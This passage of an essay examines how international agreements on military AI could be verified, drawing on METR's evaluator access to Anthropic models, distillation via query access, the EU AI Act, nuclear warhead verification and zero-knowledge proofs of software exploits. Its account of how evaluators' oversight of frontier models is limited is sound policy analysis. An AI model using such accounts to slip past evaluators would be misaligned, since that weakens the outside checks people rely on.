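Commercial training data is sensitive because companies pay to license archives from publishers and hire experts to write and grade examples. A competitor with a copy would get all this work for free. The data may also contain evidence that the company broke the law. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company with a similar problem has a reason, unrelated to any treaty, to refuse inspection.

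Classified data can reveal where it came from. An aerial photograph shows what the camera can resolve and roughly where the aircraft was. If the senders of an intercepted message see it in the data, they learn that someone is listening and will change their codes or stop using that channel. A report by a human source may contain a detail that only three people knew, which could identify the source. The labels in a targeting model's training data would also show which vehicles and buildings the armed forces consider targets.

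Even a small leak of training data that contains intelligence can do great damage. A single record might get an informant killed, which a fragment of a weights file would not. An intelligence source, like an exploit, can also become worthless once the other side knows about it.

Some of these objections have practical answers. A developer could mask names before an inspection, and a government could promise to compensate companies for commercial losses. Making classified data safe to show seems much harder. If a treaty restricted what weapons may be trained to attack, inspectors would most need to see the labels that reveal the state's targets.

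### Could a state ever share its weights?

A state might be willing to let a rival have its weights, since developers often publish theirs. OpenAI, which guards its best models, released the weights of two weaker ones in August 2025. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only some months behind the best closed ones. Once an open model has caught up with a closed one, a thief would gain little by stealing the closed one's weights. A treaty could therefore let inspectors examine models only after a delay, perhaps of a year.

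Delaying inspection would work better for general-purpose models than for specialised military ones. No open model has been trained on a navy's secret sonar recordings, so the weights of a model that identifies submarines might stay valuable for as long as those submarines are in service. Old weights can also help an adversary attack a newer model that shares their weaknesses. And a delayed inspection shows whether the state was keeping the agreement a year earlier, so others may learn of a violation too late to respond.

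A state may also care more about staying ahead than about being the only one with a particular model. Once it had built a better model, such a state could safely let a rival see the older one, but only if the rival could already match it. Otherwise, sharing the older model would narrow the lead, and the rival could use it in its own AI research to close more of the gap. Inspecting only models that the rival could match would reveal little about the capabilities that worried the rival.

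The inspected state could also keep the file and let inspectors send questions to the model. This arrangement, called query access, greatly reduces what inspectors can take away but does not eliminate it. A competitor can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude in this way. An inspectorate limited to 10,000 questions would collect less than a thousandth as many.

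But inspectors who can only query a model cannot study its internal workings or retrain it to check for hidden abilities. They also have to trust that the model they are querying is the one the state really uses. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require the weights. In remarks reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), she added that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, and that better software could make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. This matters for weapons because a treaty would presumably limit what the complete system can do.

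Researchers are also working on technical methods for checking a model while keeping it confidential. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines confidentiality as protecting models, data and code from unauthorised access, especially theft.

### What companies let outsiders see at home

Oversight of an AI company within its own country should be easier than inspection between rival states. Domestic evaluators usually have no model of their own to improve, courts can enforce confidentiality agreements, and the two sides are not potential military enemies. If even these evaluators get limited access, foreign inspectors are unlikely to get more.

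Government institutes rely largely on voluntary arrangements. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had let Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test versions of its models with and without safeguards, read documents about how the safeguards worked, and see the scores that its filters assigned to their messages. A company can provide all of this while keeping the weights on its own servers.

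Private evaluators have had several kinds of access. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, had 10 business days to send the model questions and read its reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, and let METR interview a staff member. METR relied mainly on this information from the company and ran only a few tests itself. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

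Companies have sometimes given outsiders more access than that. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in those months in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". By then, Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

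According to EconoTimes, the METR team consists of six people who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides which information falls into those categories. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners who work inside large banks. This makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal authority and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

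*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance for judging such arrangements. At the lowest, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. The best existing practice had reached only this level in January 2026. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is yet feasible. METR had deeper access in October 2026 than the paper had found in January, but treaty inspectors would need the highest level.

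### METR's redacted assessment

In November 2026 METR published its findings on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic had shown METR measurements from inside the training process, the amount of computing used for each kind of training, forecasts for a future model, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

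METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But it also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

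The remaining evidence is much weaker than the conclusion. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of 1.9, but that results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. A reader with only this analysis could not rule out that almost nothing had changed. METR was more confident because of material the public cannot see, and it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

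Outsiders' conclusions can depend on which version of a document they read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

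METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, so Anthropic could not hide evidence without readers knowing. Treaty inspectors could ask for the same right, which would help a third country that read their report. The main difficulty in arms control, however, is letting inspectors see the evidence in the first place. METR's staff could look at Anthropic's measurements because they had agreed not to pass them on to OpenAI or Google, but an inspector from a rival state works for the government that would benefit from those measurements.

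Anthropic protects more than its model weights. Its stated reason for removing information was that it could help other developers move faster, and elsewhere it describes computing and training information as commercially sensitive. A treaty that kept inspectors away from the weights but opened the training records would therefore still meet strong resistance.

### European powers and the military exclusion

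In the European Union, access no longer depends entirely on the company's consent. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents about general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the interface that customers use or by "further appropriate technical means", including access to source code. The article granting this power doesn't mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to include them.

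Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In return, officials must protect trade secrets and source code. These rules show that governments can require outside access to advanced models when they have authority over the company and control its access to a valuable market.

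The same law excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A general-purpose model that a company sells in Europe remains subject to the Commission's oversight even if an army is one of the customers, but a system that the army builds from it solely for military use is excluded. A model that a defence ministry trained for its own forces would presumably be excluded too. European governments accepted outside scrutiny of commercial AI but not of their own armed forces' AI, even by a body they had created themselves.

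### How far companies predict states

States would probably try to protect at least as much as companies do. Both fear helping a competitor catch up, but states have further reasons for secrecy. An enemy could use a military model's weights to calculate paint patterns that hide its tanks from the model, and military training data is more likely to contain the names of informants. States also lack some of the companies' reasons to disclose information, such as customers and investors who want to know that a product is safe.

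In other respects, companies are a poor guide to how states would behave. Anthropic did not get to see OpenAI's training records in exchange for giving METR access. Two states could open their models to each other, and each might value what it learned about the other's forces more than the secrets it gave up. A state also has less to fear from lawsuits over its training data. It might therefore accept some inspections that a company would refuse, if its rival accepted them too and the secrets it had to reveal were not very sensitive.

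A government may not own the secrets that inspectors ask for. Armed forces increasingly use models from commercial developers, so a promise by the United States to open its military AI to inspection might require Anthropic or OpenAI to show a foreign power the product its business depends on. The government would have to persuade or compel the company, and a leak would damage the company's civilian business as well as American defence. Nuclear treaties seldom raised this problem on such a scale, because the government owned the warheads and they had no civilian market.

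## How weapons inspectors have checked secret objects without seeing them

Chemical companies and nuclear weapon designers also have secrets that an inspection could expose, and arms control negotiators have worked on this problem for decades. Their solutions share the idea of giving inspectors the answer they need to check compliance without revealing the secret behind it. For example, an inspector needs to know whether a plant makes nerve agent, but not the recipe for its pesticides. This approach has worked well for some weapons and failed for others, and the reasons help show whether it could work for code.

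### Managed access in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and opened civilian chemical plants to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). To protect commercial secrets, it provides for managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits such as covered equipment or restricted routes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets tight limits on inspections of plants whose products are not on its lists of dangerous chemicals. Inspectors must give at least 120 hours' notice and may stay for up to 24 hours unless the host agrees to more. They aim in particular to confirm that the plant has no chemicals from the most restricted list, which includes nerve agents. They focus on the declared production units and need the host's agreement to look at records, enter other parts of the site or send samples to an outside laboratory.

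A state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection by a team with no members from either country. The host must allow wider access, but it may still remove papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how these rules would work in a dispute.

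The limit on samples lets inspectors learn whether a sample matches chemicals on the treaty's lists, and almost nothing else. A full analysis might show a competitor how the plant makes its product. The rule about computers, however, would not suit a software inspection. Inspectors can do without a chemical plant's computers because they are looking for a substance, but if the weapon were a program, a host that logged off its computers would be hiding the evidence.

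### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides for no routine inspections. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, site visits and investigations. By July 2001 they had a 210-page draft, according to CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact*. On 25 July the United States rejected the draft. It also rejected any further attempt to negotiate such an agreement, according to Rissanen's *United States Rejects Protocol* (2001).

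In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator Donald Mahley said that the draft would "put national security and confidential business information at risk" and would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance. The business information belonged to drug and biotechnology companies, whose most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe or a way of growing it. The national security concern was about government biodefence laboratories, which study the diseases an attacker might use so they can develop vaccines and detectors. A visitor could learn which attacks the country had prepared for and which it had overlooked.

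Mahley also believed, according to the Arms Control Association, that visits to suspicious facilities abroad had "almost no chance of discovering anything useful", because a cheating state could hide substantial work in places it did not have to declare. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, he was arguing that deterring cheating required more access than his government could safely allow.

Most of the other governments in the talks seem to have thought the draft protected legitimate secrets well enough. Its supporters wanted to make a cheating state less confident of staying hidden, which is easier than catching it. The talks also involved a dispute over export controls, which Mahley accused other countries of using the talks to weaken. Some observers believed the talks would have failed even without the American rejection.

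Still, detecting a banned substance usually proves less in biology than in chemistry. Nerve agent in a pesticide plant is strong evidence of a violation, but anthrax in a laboratory may be there for vaccine research. To tell whether the laboratory is violating the treaty, inspectors would have to judge its purpose, and the best evidence of that is in the research plans and records that the state wants to protect. Exploits raise the same difficulty, because states do not use them only as weapons.

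### Counting warheads through a missile canister

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, a missile with three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, which had one warhead and a longer range. The Soviet Union planned to station SS-25s at former SS-20 bases. The missiles sat in sealed canisters on launch vehicles, and American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister could hide an SS-20.

The two governments agreed to let inspectors measure neutrons outside the canister. Warheads emit neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base of each type and took benchmark readings, which its Soviet escorts confirmed. At later inspections, both sides recorded the data. The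 missile passed if its canister's readings were within 50 percent of the benchmark; otherwise, the Soviet Union had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened.

The measurement could distinguish one warhead from three but revealed very little about how either was built. The method therefore needed no special equipment to hide the secret. Opening a random canister gave some protection against a host that had learned to fool the detector. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that the radiation measurement was the treaty's only provision for checking the nuclear parts of a weapon. According to Sandia Lab News, inspectors later used the same equipment under START and New START to check objects declared non-nuclear.

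A similar arrangement for software would need an outward sign that clearly distinguished permitted programs from forbidden ones. The owner would also have to be willing to let inspectors examine a few programs directly, which is a lot to ask of the owner of an exploit.

### From golden copy to green light

As Perry (2025) explains in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, a treaty that reduced whole stockpiles would have to cover warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carry them. Inspectors would need to confirm that an object sent for dismantlement was a real warhead, because otherwise a state could dismantle fakes and keep the real ones. But the radiation that identifies a warhead can also reveal how much plutonium or uranium it contains and how that material is arranged.

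The usual proposal starts with a reference warhead, called a template or golden copy, that both sides accept as genuine. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes how to obtain one. Inspectors and hosts visit a missile base unannounced and take a weapon at random. They can presume it is genuine, since a state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent. They move the weapon under seal and joint custody to a building where technicians remove the pit, the hollow sphere of nuclear material at its core.

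A detector then measures the reference pit, either by recording its radiation or by passing neutrons through it, and does the same with each pit the host presents for inspection. Inspectors cannot look at the measurements, so they use an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result. It compares each pit's measurement with the reference pit's and turns on a green light if they match or a red one if they don't.

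A barrier can also work without a golden copy by testing for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such a system in the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that a narrow range of accepted values can reveal information about the design, while a wide range makes it easier for a fake to pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston write in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the host also knows in advance exactly which fakes will pass. A golden copy is harder to imitate, but its measurements are secret and have to be stored.

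Some of these systems are fairly mature, but Mayhew and colleagues note that none has yet been used in a treaty. Politics is a large part of the reason. The Trilateral Initiative lost political momentum, and Panda and McKeon consider politics the main obstacle to nuclear verification in general. The initiative also left unresolved the technical question of how both sides could trust the equipment.

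### Who can trust the device?

The inspected state, or host, fears that the barrier could leak secrets through a hidden memory or transmitter that passes the measurements to the inspectors. Its check for leaks is called certification. The inspectors fear that the barrier will give false results, for example because the host has added a hidden switch that turns on the green light for any object. Their check for this is called authentication. The two checks conflict. Inspectors may want to take the device apart afterwards to confirm that it worked properly, but by then it has handled secret data, and the host has good reason to keep it.

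Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, describe how both sides checked the simple neutron counters used under New START. Inspectors had to hand over their equipment 30 days in advance. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it in their presence, and stored it between inspections. The inspectors' own check was little more than holding a radioactive source near the detector to see whether the count rose.

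That would not be enough for an information barrier, because it contains a computer. One American prototype ran Windows XP. To trust a barrier, both states would have to check its code as thoroughly as inspectors would check a drone's, and search its chips for hidden circuits. They could make this easier by designing the barrier together and keeping it simple.

Comparing hashes of the source code can miss tampering. Vavrek and colleagues point out that a changed setting elsewhere on the computer could make the analysis program load a different software library without changing the program's hash. They propose running the device through a secret series of random settings before the host receives it, and repeating the series when it comes back. In a demonstration with a caesium source, they altered a common software library in two ways, and the outputs revealed the tampering both times. They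 still describe authentication as an open problem.

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted barrier. They built their own around an Apple IIe home computer. Its processor, a design from the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped them all. Chipmakers at that time could not have planned to sabotage an inspection device that did not yet exist. The computer needed two to three minutes to detect subtle differences between radioactive sources. Both states would still have to check its program and the circuit boards that Kütt and Glaser added.

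### A comparison that never records the secret

In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed avoiding the barrier by adapting zero-knowledge proofs to physical objects. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Their earlier paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles, and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting equal numbers of marbles in the two buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If the totals are equal, the bags held equal numbers. Bob can't work out how many marbles came from the bags, because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

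In the warhead version, neutrons replace the marbles. A neutron source stands on one side of the object and a row of detectors on the other. The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to exactly the number of neutrons that the golden copy would block at that position. If the object matches the golden copy, every detector ends up with as many bubbles as a fresh detector would have with no object in the way. The table shows this with invented numbers for two detectors.

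| Bubbles | Behind a thick part | Behind a thin part |
|---|---|---|
| Added in secret by the host | 800 | 300 |
| Added during inspection, genuine warhead | 400 | 900 |
| **Total, genuine warhead** | **1,200** | **1,200** |
| Added during inspection, fake with less metal | 700 | 900 |
| **Total, fake** | **1,500** | **1,200** |

Inspectors know beforehand that a genuine warhead will give about 1,200 bubbles everywhere, with some random variation, so seeing this result tells them only that the objects match.

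A dishonest host could prepare detectors to suit a fake, so the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes with which object, including the golden copy. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) calculates the odds for ten objects. The host's best plan is to present nine fakes with nine matching sets of detectors, plus one honest set for the golden copy. The honest set has a one in ten chance of being paired with the golden copy, in which case the host goes undetected. Otherwise at least one object is paired with the wrong detectors, and if the test misses a mismatch one time in ten, the host's total chance of going undetected is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Repeating the inspection with new detectors reduces this to about 4 percent, and a third round reduces it to less than 1 percent. For a single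 test object, Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

A host that cheats also risks revealing its secrets, because secrecy is guaranteed only if the host follows the rules. If the detectors do not match the object, the bubbles no longer form a flat pattern, and the inspectors learn something about the design.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium cover. When the cubes were arranged correctly, all seven detectors gave counts scattered around the expected 1,191. The test clearly detected when the cubes were swapped from left to right, when a steel cube was added and when one was missing. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect, since chance alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 percent of the time. The experiment used one angle,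 one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

Even if the detectors contain no electronics, the host might cheat by swapping them. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes giving each detector an irregular internal structure that scatters laser light in a distinctive pattern, so that inspectors can recognise the ones they brought.

### Five hundred parts and no software

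In May 2026 a team from MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory presented an information barrier that has electronics but no digital processor. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues explain in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026) that a modern barrier may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-rays to show. Their barrier has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and capacitors, which either side can X-ray or break open.

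The device sends pulses of neutrons through the object to a detector two metres away. Fast neutrons arrive before slow ones, so the arrival time gives a neutron's energy. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies. Uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, leaves a dip in the signal about 56 microseconds after the pulse. A complete record of arrival times would reveal much about a warhead, so the circuit passes on the detector's signal only in two agreed windows. Only 15 of the parts carry the full signal. The first window, from 54 to 58 microseconds, covers the dip. The second, from 95 to 105 microseconds, serves as a comparison because uranium has no such dip there. A capacitor that charges at a steady rate acts as the clock, and a row of lights shows the count in binary.

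Even two counts could reveal something about the uranium, so the host also places a foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. Inspectors see only the combined effect of foil and object, which is enough for a comparison as long as the foil stays the same.

Kowitt and colleagues used a thin plate of highly enriched uranium as the golden copy and a plate of depleted uranium, which contains little uranium-235, as the fake. They divided the count in the first window by the count in the second. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched plate and 0.482 for the fake, a difference of six standard deviations. Two measurements of the enriched plate on different days agreed. The neutron source ran steadily on those two days, but at other times its output varied by more than 15 percent within a day.

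The experiment shows that a barrier without software can distinguish two very different plates. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested it on plutonium or on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. They also do not say how the two sides would certify the detector, power supply and cables, any of which someone could tamper with.

One proposal is for the inspecting state to supply several identical copies of the equipment. The host would take apart and examine all but two, destroying them in the process. If inspectors had rigged two of ten copies, the chance that the host would happen to keep both is about 2 percent. If they had rigged only one, it would survive one time in five. Comparing it with the remaining unrigged copy would expose a false count but not necessarily a hidden recording, which is what the host fears most.

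### Where the analogy fails for code

Code is easier than a warhead to compare with a golden copy, because the comparison takes only a hash rather than a neutron source and bubble detectors. Inspectors could obtain the golden copy as they would for warheads, by picking a deployed drone at random and recording the hash of its software.

But a match between two files proves much less than a match between two pits. A pit that matches the golden copy is real, and the state has one fewer once technicians have dismantled it. When two files match, inspectors still don't know what the program can do or whether the state has others. Similarity is also a poor guide to how a program behaves, because changing a single line can make it behave quite differently, whereas a pit nearly identical to the golden copy will work in nearly the same way.

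Copying is an even bigger problem for inspectors. A new warhead requires kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which come from large plants that leave records and waste. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, it let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and they could reconstruct the programme's past and check that the state had declared everything. Copying an exploit or a set of weights uses no special material, so inspectors have no quantities to add up.

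Seals and tags do much less for files than for warheads, because files can be copied. Perry describes a "warhead passport", an encrypted record that follows each warhead from place to place. The passport depends on accurate inventories and on a warhead being in only one place at a time. A seal on a hard drive accounts for the drive but not for its contents, which may also be stored elsewhere. Files also have no physical signature, so a drive that holds an exploit looks the same from outside as one that holds payroll records.

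A data centre is a building full of machines, so it has more in common with a warhead than the files inside it do.

| | Warhead | File of code or weights | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard to copy** | Yes, it needs scarce nuclear material | No, a copy takes seconds or minutes | Yes, it needs chips, a building and a large power supply |
| **Physical signature** | Yes, radiation that depends on its material | No | Partly: power use and heat show that it is running, but not what it is computing |
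| **Can be sealed and tagged** | Yes | Only one copy at a time | Partly: inspectors can tag chips and seal cabinets, but the software can still change |

Inspectors could therefore count the chips in a declared data centre and check on later visits that they were still there, much as they counted missiles under New START. This would work best for large sites. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that advances in AI also come from small laboratories and computing clusters, which are harder to find than the plants that make nuclear material.

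The precedents are much less useful for finding out what the chips have computed. Inspectors would face the authentication problem again with any device that recorded the chips' work, and with the chips themselves if they had to rely on data from them. After thirty years, nuclear states had still not agreed on a barrier that both sides could trust. The latest attempt uses only 500 parts, while a single modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors.

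## Proving things about exploits without revealing them

A warhead inspection depends on a detector that both states trust, because someone has to measure a physical object. An exploit is data, so its owner can prove things about it by exchanging messages with the other state, with each side calculating on its own computer. Digital zero-knowledge proofs, which Glaser, Barak and Goldston adapted for warheads, work this way.

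### A secret number

Suppose Alice knows a secret number and wants to convince Bob of this without telling him what it is. They work only with remainders after division by 77. Alice's secret is 10, and she has announced that its square leaves the remainder 23, since 100 is 77 plus 23. They then play several rounds of a game:

1. Alice picks a random number, say 6, and sends Bob the remainder of its square, 36.
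2. Bob flips a coin.
3. If it lands heads, Alice sends 6, and Bob checks that 6 × 6 leaves 36. If it lands tails, she multiplies her random number by her secret and sends 60. Bob checks that 60 × 60 leaves the same remainder as 36 × 23, which is 58.

A cheat who doesn't know the secret can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, because anyone with both answers could divide 60 by 6 to get the secret, 10. A cheat fails each round half the time, so the chance of passing 20 rounds in a row is less than one in a million.

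Bob learns nothing about the secret because he sees only one answer in each round. He could write a convincing record of the game on his own by choosing the coin flips first and then picking numbers to suit them, so the record is worthless as evidence to anyone who wasn't there. An inspecting state that had followed such a proof would know the answer but could not use the record to persuade its allies.

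With a divisor as small as 77, Bob could find the secret by trial and error. In practice the divisor would have hundreds of digits and be the product of two secret prime numbers. Finding the secret would then be as hard as finding the primes.

### Running a program inside a proof

The claim "I know an input that makes this program misbehave" has the same form as Alice's claim, with a program in place of squaring. According to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026), proof systems need the claim written as a circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications. Some systems then produce a short proof that takes milliseconds to check, even if the original computation took hours. But building a circuit by hand for every program is slow and error-prone.

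Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, presented a tool that builds the circuit automatically for programs written in C, C++ or Rust. It works in four steps:

1. Both sides compile the program's source code, which both can see, into instructions for a very simple imaginary computer.
2. The owner of the exploit runs the program on it and records the computer's state after every instruction.
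3. Both sides generate the same circuit. It checks that each recorded state follows from the one before, that every read from memory returns what the program last wrote there, and that something forbidden happened during the run.
4. The owner feeds the record into the circuit using a zero-knowledge protocol, and the other side learns only whether it passes.

"Something forbidden" needs a definition that the owner can't abuse. For memory errors, the circuit tracks which parts of memory the program has reserved and counts any access elsewhere as an error. A faulty access might land in another reserved block and go unnoticed, so the owner may choose where the blocks lie. But an owner free to place blocks anywhere could make them overlap and produce an error in a sound program. Cheesecloth prevents this by confining the blocks to fixed slots that cannot overlap.

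Cheesecloth also covers vulnerabilities that leak data, such as Heartbleed. An attacker sent a server a short message but claimed it was long. The server replied with the message plus the contents of adjacent memory, which could include another user's password. Ordinary analysis tools warn that a program may leak data, but a proof has to establish that it does. Cheesecloth therefore labels the password and follows it only through steps that certainly preserve it, such as copying. As a result, it misses some real leaks but reports no false ones.

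Cuéllar and colleagues proved three real flaws in older versions of public software. All three were already known.

| Program | Flaw | Steps in the run | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, which converts images for the Game Boy Advance | Writes outside reserved memory | 5,000 | 2 min 42 s | 416 MB |
| FFmpeg, which converts and streams video | Writes outside reserved memory | 79,000 | 1 h 10 min | 10 GB |
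| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | Heartbleed | 1.3 million | 23 h 41 min | 203 GB |

The paper's text gives about 37 hours and 460 gigabytes for OpenSSL, so the last row is only a rough guide. A longer journal version, *Cheesecloth*, appeared in November 2025.

Cuéllar and colleagues cut the OpenSSL run from 25 million steps to 1.3 million by publicly running everything before the secret input, so that part needed no proof. A modern processor executes 1.3 million steps in less than a thousandth of a second, so proving longer attacks is a serious problem. In Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth* (2024), one of the tool's developers considers an attack that overloads a program for 10 trillion processor cycles, and says that proving it step by step would take "tens or even hundreds of years". The team was trying to condense such runs with algebra. A proof about how someone trained an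 AI model would involve far more computation.

Both states would also have to trust the tool, which contains about 34,000 lines of the developers' own code and relies on Clang, a large public compiler. That is a lot to review, but each side can take its time and doesn't have to hand a device back and forth.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

Not every flaw can be used as a weapon. *Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes a test that triggers a flaw in isolation from one that gives an attacker some power over a deployed system, such as the ability to read its files. Other defences may stop an attack even when the flaw is real. Some types of flaw also have no reliable automatic test, which makes it difficult to express "misbehaves" as a circuit.

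Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, addressed the first of these problems by proving that an exploit works on a particular chip. They modelled the MSP430, a small processor common in embedded devices, and used compiled programs exactly as the chip would run them, so they needed no source code. Their proof shows that the program reached a state that should have been impossible, such as a lock being open without the password having been entered.

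They tested it on Microcorruption, a set of public hacking exercises about a smart lock. The shortest of the nine runs they report had 2,392 processor cycles, and its proof took 22 seconds and 295 megabytes. The longest had 50,823 cycles, and its proof took about seven and a half minutes and 6 gigabytes.

That longest exercise included a common defence that places code at random positions in memory so that attackers cannot predict where it is. The chip's random numbers have only 65,536 possible values, so an owner with a weak exploit could secretly retry until the positions suited it, then prove only that run. Green and colleagues prevent this by having the owner commit to the exploit before the verifier supplies the random numbers.

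Proving that an exploit beats a weak random defence requires a live exchange, because a published proof would establish only that the exploit worked for some set of random numbers. For other exploits, the proof needs no conversation, because a hash of the owner's own messages replaces Bob's coin flips. The owner could publish such a proof or carry it out of a secure building on a drive, and anyone could check it.

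Neither system, as published, could have proved that an exploit like EternalBlue works. Cheesecloth needs source code, which Microsoft does not publish for Windows, and Green and colleagues modelled a chip far simpler than a PC's. Such proofs are easier for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, because the virtual computer that runs them has an exact public definition. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes proofs that show the blockchain's state before and after an attack (for example, that an account has been emptied) but hide the steps in between.

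Green and colleagues were addressing a commercial problem. A researcher who has found an exploit fears that a buyer will look at it and then refuse to pay, while the buyer fears paying for an exploit that doesn't work. Two states that agreed to give up ten exploits each would have the same problem. Each could prove that its ten worked before either revealed them, which would serve the same purpose as confirming that a warhead is genuine before dismantling it. The proofs would not stop a state from choosing its ten least useful exploits.

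### What the statement gives away

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement, but the statement itself may reveal too much. To check a Cheesecloth proof, the other state has to know the program, its version and the general type of flaw. It also learns an upper limit on the length of the run. Cuéllar and colleagues say nobody has a formal way to measure how much such details reveal, and they call for one.

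Naming the program may be the most damaging of these disclosures, since a rival could use AI models to search the named version for the named type of flaw. If the rival found the flaw, the proof would have harmed the owner almost as much as revealing the exploit.

An owner could hide which program the exploit attacks by proving "I have an exploit for at least one of these hundred programs". A longer list would help a rival less, but the proof would also show less about what the owner could attack. An earlier system, Stack, handles claims of this form efficiently, but its evaluation used code snippets of up to 50 lines.

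### Why states cannot just exchange hashes

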